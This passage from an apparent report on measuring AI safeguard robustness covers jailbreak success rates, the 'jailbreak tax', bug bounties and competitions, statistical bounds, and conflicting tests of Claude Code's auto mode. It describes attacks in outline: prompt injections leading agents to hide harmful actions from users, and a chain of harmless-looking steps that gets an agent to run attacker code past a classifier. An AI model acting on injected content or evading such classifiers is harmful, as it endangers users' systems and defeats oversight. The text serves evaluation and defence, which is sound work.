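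The study's June version used three graders, one of which approved at least 99% of the responses it graded. With the new panel, tree search's success rate fell from 11.5% to 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and from 6.1% to 5.0% against Fable 5.

The number of votes required matters just as much. This table gives combined success rates for tree search and one-shot persuasion, including the rates for Fable 5.1 that Franco added in the revision.

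| Votes required | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 4.45% | 9.91% | 10.39% |
| At least 2 | 4.13% | 9.75% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 | 3.53% | 9.35% | 8.68% |
| At least 4 | 2.72% | 8.19% | 5.76% |
| All 5 | 0.82% | 4.11% | 1.37% |

Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate under every rule, so that result is fairly secure. Opus 4.8 looks weaker than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough to count a response as a success, and stronger when more are required. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is also less reliable because Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacking model. Rates drop steeply when the rule requires five votes instead of four, mostly because Gemini 3.8 Flash judged only 20% of the flagged responses harmful, while the other four graders judged 58% to 67% harmful.

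Agreement within a panel doesn't prove that its verdict is right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its graders were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Franco had no large human check of the confirmed successes, but a small manual reading showed that about a fifth of the responses opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the material anyway. A person who read only the first lines would have misjudged them. The panel never saw responses that the first grader had marked as failed attacks, so it couldn't catch any successes that grader had missed.

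A low success rate can also mean that a system seldom answers. Fable 5 responded in 56% of the attempts in the table, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among tree-search attempts that got an answer, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under this attack comes largely from declining to reply. Declining is still real protection, because an attacker who gets no answer has failed. But the success rate among answered attempts is more relevant to anyone considering loosening whatever keeps Fable 5 from replying.

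### Whether jailbroken models give worse answers

A response can be detailed, relevant and wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without judging dangerous material. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbroke them and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

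jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

The jailbroken model's accuracy is calculated only on the questions it answered. If a model normally gets 90% right and gets 45% right when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is 50%, because it has lost half its normal accuracy.

Nikolić and colleagues measured the "jailbreak tax", the share of its accuracy a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak. The tax reached 92% in mathematics, but some attacks barely reduced accuracy. Attacks with similar success rates could have very different taxes, so the success rate did not indicate the quality of the answers. The tax was about as high on the largest Llama 3.1 model as on the smaller ones.

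Newer models lose much less accuracy. In the Anthropic paper *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only 7.7%. Many of the attacks encode the request, and the weaker models often failed to decode it. The two papers used different attacks and different models, which may be why only the second found that more capable models lose less accuracy. The attacks that reduced accuracy most in the 2025 paper had another model rewrite the prompt, whereas those in the 2026 paper inserted the question into a fixed template.

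The strongest attack, AISI's automated Boundary Point Jailbreaking, was among those that reduced accuracy least. It lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%. On the three models protected by Anthropic's classifiers, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifiers. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

That is sensible advice, but the tax has not disappeared. In a preliminary test on a longer agent task, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals by 40% on average. The main experiments covered one company's models and used harmless questions, and most of the 28 attacks do not get past current classifiers. Timm and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the tax disappears as models improve, which is a stronger claim than these results support. A tester can reasonably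 assume that a jailbroken frontier model answers short factual questions nearly as well as it ordinarily would, but should check whether it completes long tasks.

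## Running bug bounties and public competitions

Once testers have defined what counts as a successful attack, they can pay other people to attempt one. In a bug bounty, a developer offers money for valid reports of successful attacks. An invited bounty admits selected people for a limited period, while a standing programme accepts reports all year. A public competition is open to almost anyone for a few days or weeks and often covers several developers' models. CAISI values competitions because they produce attacks tailored to current models, which a fixed set of prompts can't provide. But the organiser gives up control over who attacks what and for how long, so it is hard to calculate a meaningful attack success rate from the results.

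Paying for jailbreaks is fairly new. Anthropic already ran an invitation-only bounty for its released models when it began offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* slightly overstated the case when it reported in August 2024 that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output.

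### Setting the rules

The organiser first decides which system people may attack and which harms count. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered biology questions put to GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so a jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT would not have qualified. Anthropic's standing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives participants free access to its most advanced model and the classifiers currently deployed on it. This keeps the test relevant, but the system changes over time, so a year of reports doesn't describe any one version.

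Bounties on dangerous subjects usually restrict who can take part. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants for the $15,000 bounty, judging them on available time, experience and ethical judgment. Participants in Anthropic's standing programme and in OpenAI's also sign confidentiality agreements, which limit what the public learns about the results.

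The rules also have to define a valid break. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty*, a single prompt had to get answers to all ten questions from a clean chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation. The GPT-5.5 bounty had only five questions. If a jailbreak works on each question 90% of the time, independently, it will work on all five 59% of the time but on all ten only 35%.

Triage means checking whether a report is in scope, new and reproducible. In its separate bounty for ordinary software flaws, Anthropic pays only the first person to report each flaw. Its jailbreak programme pays only for "novel" jailbreaks, so the number of payments probably understates how many people found a jailbreak. Triage can fail if nobody reads the reports. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, relays one researcher's allegation that Anthropic has not answered reports of a jailbreak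 that still works.

Payment rules affect how long people keep trying. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5 and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. Once someone wins such a prize, other participants have little financial reason to keep trying for it. Anthropic's ongoing programme instead pays on a sliding scale, at the company's discretion.

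The result of a public competition can depend on when it closes. When Anthropic opened a public demonstration of its classifiers for seven days in February 2025, nobody passed every level until the sixth day. If it had closed after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody had passed them all. A standing programme has no closing date, so the developer can choose a favourable time to announce that nobody has succeeded. It could avoid this problem by setting its reporting dates in advance.

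### Anthropic's first bounty and public demonstration

The $15,000 bounty tested constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic trains on examples that a model generates from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. The prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it much too strict for a real product.

Participants had to find one jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A grading model compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it earned at least half as many points for detail. For most of the bounty, participants could see which of their answers had passed and then resubmit once.

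Sharma and colleagues counted 183 active participants, meaning people who sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. These participants submitted 113 reports over two months and earned $95,000 in total, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about their hours. No report had passing answers to all ten questions, though nine reports had more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's to pass, no report had more than five passing answers.

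The finding of no universal jailbreak depends on requiring answers to all ten questions. Under FAR.AI's 75% threshold, a report with eight passing answers would have qualified. But the passing answers often scored higher than their quality warranted. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grader, either by rewording questions until they looked harmless or by producing answers that gained points through length.

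One report appeared to include all ten answers, but it was helped by an implementation error that let up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) through after a classifier had flagged the output. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, which is reasonable for judging the classifiers. A test of a finished product should count such a break, because an attacker gets the answers whichever part of the system failed.

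Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the participants' queries against different configurations. Even a model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers. The attack success rate was about 14% with ordinary safety training and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. The classifiers clearly helped, but the 0.5% looks less impressive against a baseline of 16%.

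The public demonstration had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Four passed every level, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, partly because its attacker had to supply parts of the last answer.

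Anthropic added prizes on the third day, offering $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total. A chart on the page shows that 339 people passed the first level, which is also the reported number of participants. Anthropic seems to have left out anyone who tried the first level and failed, so the share of people who succeeded was probably below 4 in 339 (1.2%).

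The grader was a problem here too, refusing to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed only 0.26% of all results, and regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped one level short.

### Later bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That bounty closed on May 18, 2025, and Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty for Claude Opus 4. Its closing note does not state how many jailbreaks were found or how many hours participants spent. The standing programme now pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats.

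Some participants may use free access to a model for their own work, so counting every query could overstate the amount of red-teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tested a successor to the 2025 classifiers, therefore counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers. This filter is sensible but rough, because it keeps a genuine attacker's harmless queries and could exclude a skilled attacker whose requests rarely set off a classifier.

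When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that testers in an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes how the end of US export controls let the company restore access to the model. After that, in July, the company opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform.

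Valid breaks are harder to define for hacking than for a fixed list of weapons questions. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block malware and exploit development, but it doesn't object in principle to the model finding flaws that other widely available models can find. The classifiers still block many such requests as a precaution. Getting one of these requests past the classifiers counts as a bypass, but it gives an attacker almost nothing new. Reviewers therefore have to judge what the answer adds, as well as whether a classifier failed. Anthropic's announcement excludes tricks that reveal the system prompt and includes a draft severity scale, but gives no payment amounts or closing date.

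OpenAI has run a similar series of biology bounties. The first covered ChatGPT agent, and *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the dates for the next round. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026).

| Target | Period | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | Testing from September 16, 2025 | 10 | $25,000 |
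| GPT-5.5 | Applications from April 23, 2026; testing until July 27 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 onwards | Standing programme from July 2026 | Not stated | $50,000 |

OpenAI did not say in its July announcement whether anyone had won an earlier prize, how many people had taken part or how long they had spent trying. The higher reward might mean that nobody had won, or that OpenAI had come to see a break as more serious. Without this information, the bounties provide almost no public evidence about how strong the safeguards are.

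### Gray Swan's two competitions

Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long contest in March and April 2025, with funding from AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Participants tried to make AI agents with simulated tools break their rules in 44 specified ways, by chatting with them directly or through prompt injection. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times. An automated grader graded each submission first, and AISI's experts handled appeals. Gray Swan paid $171,800 to 161 people.

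Dividing all breaks by all chats gives an attack success rate of 3.5%. Rates for individual models ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the research paper on the same contest, gives an overall rate of 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. It defines the rate using user sessions instead of chats, which probably explains much of the difference, since one session can contain many chats. Participants also broke every model on every behaviour at least once, so the rate is 100% when counted by pairs of model and behaviour.

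A later contest, the one CAISI helped to analyse, covered only indirect prompt injection and had a $40,000 prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 of them succeeded. The contest tested 13 models, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded at least once against every model. They succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

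In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a grading model checked whether the agent's final message hid this from the user. Gray Swan asked for developers' classifiers to be turned off, so the success rates are for the models without that protection.

Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for grading. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded. Those successes made up 3.2% of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues calculate the success rate from all attempts, which is the better choice because people mostly submit attacks that seem to have worked. Both figures leave out any successful attacks that participants didn't submit.

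### How prizes and learning affect the rate

In a competition, the attack success rate depends on how participants divide their attempts between scenarios, so it can change even when the model's security doesn't. Suppose a model is tested on two scenarios, one in which half of all attempts succeed and one in which 1% do. If participants divide their attempts equally, the rate is 25.5%. If the prize is for breaking each scenario once, a persistent participant needs on average two attempts for the easy one and 100 for the hard one, so the rate is 2 in 102, or about 2%. If every break earns money, participants will concentrate on the easy scenario and the rate will approach 50%.

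Something similar may have happened in the 2025 contest, where the main ranking counted unique breaks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the hardest models to break, received 118,905 chats, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, one of the easiest. Participants probably moved on from Llama once they had broken it and kept trying with Claude. In the prompt injection contest, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and the much more resistant Opus 4.5 only about 12,000.

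In 2025, the top five participants each had exactly 924 unique breaks, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 44 × 21, each may have elicited all 44 behaviours on 21 models, leaving nothing more to break. The top ten of almost 2,000 participants accounted for at least 14% of all breaks.

Contestants also learn as they go, so a model that joins late faces people who already have working attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the attack success rate for OpenAI's o3. In the prompt injection contest, contestants broke several models more often after the first few thousand attempts, possibly because they had found an effective approach and were reusing it. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

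The ranking of models in that contest is probably more reliable than the attack success rates. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and most models faced 130 to 160 people. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of attackers and the success rate. That doesn't rule out an effect from differences in attackers' skill, since the 50 most active users accounted for about 88% of the activity.

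Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the rates also include failed attempts by beginners and people still experimenting. When the team reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Someone who already has a good attack on Opus 4.5 can therefore expect a success rate far above 0.5%.

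### Bounds from hours without a find

Bounties often count breaks but not attempts, so developers tend to report the hours participants spent instead. Sharma and colleagues estimated these hours from usage logs and adjusted them using participants' own reports. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is therefore conservative, although they acknowledge that self-reported hours may be too high.

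Even when nobody finds a break, the hours put a limit on how often breaks are likely to occur. If breaks occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

At the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, this chance is 5%. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

λ = 3.0 ÷ T

If testers find no breaks in 3,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3.0/3,000, or about one break per 1,000 hours. If they find one break, the 3.0 becomes 4.74. The table applies this calculation to Anthropic's results.

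| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty, headline figure | 3,000 | 0 | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| First bounty, average estimate | 4,720 | 0 | 1 per 1,580 hours |
| Public demonstration | 3,700 | 1 | 1 per 780 hours |
| Fable 5 bounty | 1,000 | 0 | 1 per 330 hours |

Fable 5 has the weakest bound only because its bounty had the fewest hours. The one find in the demonstration doesn't show that its classifiers were weaker than the prototype in the first bounty. If the true rate were one find per 3,700 hours in both tests, the first bounty's 3,000 hours would still produce no finds 44% of the time.

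The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful, however. The 183 active participants in the first bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each. If a universal jailbreak takes one skilled person 40 hours of continuous work, a group whose members each spend less than that could log thousands of hours without finding one. Skill matters just as much. If only five of the 183 were skilled enough to succeed and each spent the average time, the relevant total is about 129 hours, and the bound becomes one break per 43 hours.

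Counting people instead of hours avoids part of this problem. If none of 183 people succeed, we can be 95% confident that at most 1.6% of similar people would succeed in similar conditions. This estimate may not apply to a government team or a criminal group, which may be very different from the participants. In a brief test, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, although bounty participants had not found one in more than 1,000 hours.

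Conditions in a bounty can also favour the attacker. In the demonstration, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real product it could fix the weaknesses it found. The bounds may overstate how often similarly skilled people would break the same classifiers in everyday use.

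### What an unclaimed prize shows

It is tempting to treat an unclaimed $15,000 prize as evidence that a break costs more than $15,000. But attackers don't know in advance that they will succeed. Someone motivated only by money will keep trying as long as

chance of winning × prize > hours needed × value of an hour

A person who values their time at $100 an hour would spend up to 150 hours on a $15,000 prize if they were certain to win, but only 15 hours if they had a 10% chance. At those odds, a $50,000 prize would justify 50 hours. An unclaimed prize therefore shows only that nobody found a qualifying break with the effort they were willing to make. The prize may have attracted few skilled people, or the confidentiality terms may have put them off.

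A claimed prize is also a poor estimate of cost. The $55,000 that Anthropic paid after the demonstration works out at about $15 per hour of participants' time, and the $95,000 from the first bounty at about $20. Many participants must have had other motives, such as curiosity or reputation. At $100 an hour, the demonstration's 3,700 hours would have cost $370,000, far more than the $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak. The winner's own time may have been worth much less than the prize. Hiring a similar crowd would cost something closer to $370,000, while a single talented attacker might need something closer to $20,000.

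Prizes also affect how serious the jailbreaks are. In the first bounty, an answer earned money as soon as it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had no financial reason to improve it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger incentive might have led people to find more powerful attacks. A developer that wants to know how much harm a jailbreak could do should pay more for better answers and keep paying after the first success.

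## Stating the uncertainty and comparing two rates

Chouldechova and colleagues doubt many published comparisons of attack success rates, but they also set out when such a comparison is sound. They treat a published rate as an estimate of the chance that a certain kind of attack succeeds against the system in general, a chance nobody can observe directly. A claim that one model is safer than another is therefore a claim about those underlying chances.

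They use a medical trial to explain the difference. Suppose 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the standard one. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part.

### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues' first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. To check this, a tester has to state what counts as a success, which wider population of goals the tested ones represent, what the attacker knows and can do, and how several tries combine into one result. Huang and colleagues did not meet this condition when they compared 392 tries per goal with a single try by an older method. The older method had produced 500 successive versions of its attack for each goal, but Huang and colleagues tested only the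 last. A fairer comparison would count a success if any of 392 of those versions worked.

The second condition, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to estimate. The goals have to be harmful, and the grader's mistakes must not favour one system. Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, had an unusual way of responding safely. Two graders often marked these responses as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. A ranking based on either grader would have made Claude 2.1 look worse than it was.

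Collecting more data solves neither problem, since a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Testers often can't correct the rates afterwards either, unless they kept very detailed logs.

### Whether buyers need rankings anyway

A buyer might object that this standard is impractical. A company that has to pick a model next week will do so whether or not the published rates are comparable. Without a ranking, it will rely on price, reputation and the developers' own claims, which are probably worse guides.

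This is a fair point, but models can sometimes be ranked even when the two conditions aren't met. Chouldechova and colleagues present the conditions as sufficient for a meaningful comparison, so a comparison that doesn't meet them isn't automatically wrong. Suppose attackers had 15 tries per goal against model A and only one against model B, and A still had the lower rate. The two rates measure different things, but A did better against those attacks, because its rate with one try could not have been higher than its rate with 15. A very large gap can also support a ranking despite some measurement error. FAR.AI's expert-composed attacks included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Fable 5, and grader error could hardly explain the whole difference.

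Buyers can compare models most reliably when one tester attacks every model with the same goals, budget and grader. Even then, the ranking applies only to that tester's attacks. A company whose agents read web pages needs a ranking of resistance to prompt injection, which may differ from a ranking based on questions about explosives.

Regulators have more reason than buyers to insist on both conditions. If a law required an attack success rate below 1%, a developer could comply by testing with weaker attacks. A regulator that needs a number should therefore specify the test instead of accepting rates from developers' own tests.

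### Two tests of Claude Code's auto mode

A dispute in August 2026 shows how two sound results can seem to contradict each other. It concerned auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where a classifier instead of the user decides whether each action may go ahead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a test that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. An attack counted as a success if in real use it would have caused an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking private data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

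That wording could mean 720 attempts per model or 720 for all three, but the other results show that each model faced 720 attempts in each mode. Trajectory Labs also attacked GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The attack success rate was 5.83% in Codex's nearest equivalent to auto mode and 19.03% with full access, which correspond to 42 and 137 successes out of 720. The Claude models averaged 0.09% with permission checks off. A total of 720 attempts couldn't produce that figure, because a single success would give 0.14%, but two successes in 2,160 attempts would.

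On August 26, Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported success rates of 60% to 80% against Opus 5 in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. His attack began with a user's request to summarise a web page and led the agent, through steps that each looked harmless, to run an attacker's code. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two configurations of a second version succeeded in three of five and four of five.

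Two weeks before Rehberger's successful attack, veganmosfet used a different one to get Opus 5 to run untrusted code in six of ten runs (*Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, 2026). The classifier blocked the other four. veganmosfet still called Opus 5 in auto mode the hardest prompt injection target they had seen.

### What zero successes can rule out

A test with no successes doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. The bound from bounty hunters' hours without a find also works with attempts in place of hours. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is approximately

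3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 720 attempts, the bound is 3/720, or about 0.4%.

The usual textbook formula for a margin of error is useless here:

margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n)

With a rate of zero, the margin is also zero, as if 720 attempts had established perfect security.

### Ten runs of the same scenario

The bound of 0.4% is too low because it assumes that the 720 attempts were independent. The ten runs of each scenario share the same task and hidden text, so a model that resists the attack once will probably resist it again. If all ten runs always had the same result, the test would be equivalent to 72 independent attempts, and the bound would be about 4%.

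Most cases lie between these extremes. Statisticians describe them with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs of the same scenario are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. With m runs per scenario, the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative is

effective attempts = total attempts ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The table applies this to the 720 runs. The two middle bounds are approximate.

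| ρ | Effective attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Nobody can estimate ρ from the auto mode results, because it takes some successes to see whether they cluster. Successes did cluster in Anthropic's September tests of agents using a computer, where all five against Opus 5 came in one of the 14 scenarios. But an attack can also work on one run and fail on the next. veganmosfet recorded the severity ratings of the classifier, which blocks steps it rates above 50. The classifier rated the decisive step 78 in one run and 15 in another, where the agent had gone about it differently.

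Suppose that weak scenarios work 60% of the time and all others never work. Ten runs of each scenario would almost certainly expose any weak one, since its chance of failing ten times in a row is about 1 in 10,000. Finding none among 72 means that at most about 4% of similar scenarios are weak, which limits the average success rate to about 2.5%. A tester who doesn't want to make these assumptions should publish the 4% bound.

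Extra runs of the same scenarios would hardly have helped. With ρ at 0.5, running each of the 72 scenarios 100 times instead of ten would raise the effective number of attempts only from 131 to 143. Testing three Claude models doesn't triple the evidence either, because all three faced the same 72 scenarios. To justify the 0.4% bound without assuming anything about ρ, Trajectory Labs would have needed to run 720 different scenarios once each, and writing those would have taken far more work than rerunning 72.

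### What five runs can establish

Rehberger's samples are so small that the textbook formula fails again. For three successes in five runs, it gives a range of 17% to 103%. The exact Clopper-Pearson method avoids impossible values. The lower end of its 95% interval is the success rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

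| Attack on Opus 5 in auto mode | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger, main attack | 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| Rehberger, second version, one configuration | 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| Rehberger, second version, other configuration | 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| Rehberger, all runs | 10 of 15 | 67% | 38% to 88% |
| veganmosfet | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

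The range "60% to 80%" is the spread between the rates observed for the three variants, not a margin of error. Each variant was run five times, so 60% and 80% differ by a single successful run. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported success in "up to 80%" of attempts, which is the rate for the most successful variant. The rate across all 15 runs was 67%, and its confidence interval is reliable only if the three variants work about equally well.

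Even the lowest figure in the table, 15%, is far above the 4% bound from Trajectory Labs' test. Five runs are enough to show that the attack works often, but too few to estimate its success rate precisely. Rehberger's description of the results as "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive" is fair.

### Comparing two models in the same test

Comparing two rates requires a margin of error for the difference between them. For two independent samples, A and B, it is

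margin = 1.96 × √(rate A × (1 − rate A) ÷ n of A + rate B × (1 − rate B) ÷ n of B)

If attacks succeed on 65% of 20 goals against one model and 40% of 20 against another, the difference is 25 percentage points with a margin of error of 30 points, so the models may be equally secure. With 100 goals each, the margin falls to 13 points. Low rates need much larger samples: to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 3%, a tester needs about 1,500 independent attacks per model.

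When both models face the same scenarios, comparing the scenarios where their results differ is more informative. Each scenario had only ten runs, so the 42 successes against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent of auto mode must have come from at least five scenarios. No attack in those scenarios succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. If the two systems were equally secure, all five differences would go against Sol about 3% of the time. Even if the successes came from the fewest possible scenarios, this is reasonable evidence that Claude Code is more secure. The evidence is stronger with permission checks off, where attacks succeeded in at least 14 scenarios against Sol and at most two against each Claude model.

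That result applies to the versions and settings tested. Anthropic notes that Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools, so the test left out safeguards built into each company's browser extension. OpenAI had also released a new version of its automatic review the week before Anthropic published.

The same data provide little evidence about auto mode itself, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Attackers succeeded about twice in 2,160 attempts with permission checks off and never in 2,160 with auto mode on. Even if auto mode made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that both successes came with permission checks off. The 0.00% rate therefore can't show that the classifier works.

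Anthropic has better evidence for that. It paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, a difference too large to be due to chance.

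The test's validity is still in question. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. More importantly, a clearly dangerous command is nearly the opposite of the steps in Rehberger's attack. A pilot with the safety firm Apollo Research came closer to adversarial use by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of those attacks at first. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7%, a figure Anthropic published in the same article as the 0.00%.

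### How both results can be true

Trajectory Labs' test estimates the average success rate across a population of attacks. Rehberger searched for one attack that worked, then measured its success rate. An average can be close to zero while the best attack succeeds most of the time. If the test had included a 73rd scenario that worked in six of its ten runs, the overall rate would have been 6 out of 730, or 0.8%, even though a real attacker would use only that scenario.

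The two rates therefore don't meet the first of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions. A significance test on 0 of 720 and 10 of 15 would find a very large difference, but it wouldn't show that either result is wrong. The attackers also worked under different conditions. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and kept the scenarios fixed when newer models resisted them. Rehberger designed his attack for the system he was testing. His 15 runs measure only the finished attack, not the failed attempts during development, so they don't show how hard such an attack is to find.

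It is also unclear whether Rehberger's attack is a prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison at first treated it as one. In an update to his post, also titled *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that the agent never follows malicious instructions from the website, and called the attack "more of a confused environment attack". If he is right, it falls outside the category in which Anthropic reported 0.00%. The classification affects the statistics but hardly matters to users, who are no better off if the attacker's code reaches their computer by another route.

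### Anthropic's claims and its reply

Some Anthropic staff had made much broader claims than the test could support. Willison (2026), in a post on Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". According to Rehberger, Anthropic's Boris Cherny wrote that layers of defence could reduce the success rate of unseen indirect injections to approximately zero. Willison was sceptical before Rehberger published anything and asked for more independent confirmation.

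Anthropic's formal statements were more careful. The company still recommended isolated environments when auto mode launched in March, according to the newsletter item *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*. Near the end, the August article also acknowledges that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and did not treat the attack as a flaw to fix. According to his paraphrase, quoted by The Next Web, the company called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". It said the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and restricting its network access. Rehberger finds this hard to reconcile with the publicity for the 0.00% result. Crosley defends the reply as honest but thinks Anthropic should never have marketed the number as a property of the product.

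Crosley's view seems right. A classifier that judges actions one at a time can't be expected to catch every harmful combination of harmless-looking steps, and the reply is consistent with the caveat in the August article but not with having mitigated every attack. Reporting the result as 0.00% also implies more precision than 72 scenarios can provide. "No successes in 72 scenarios, with a 95% upper bound of about 4% for similar attacks" would have been just as favourable to Anthropic, and Rehberger's result would not have contradicted it.

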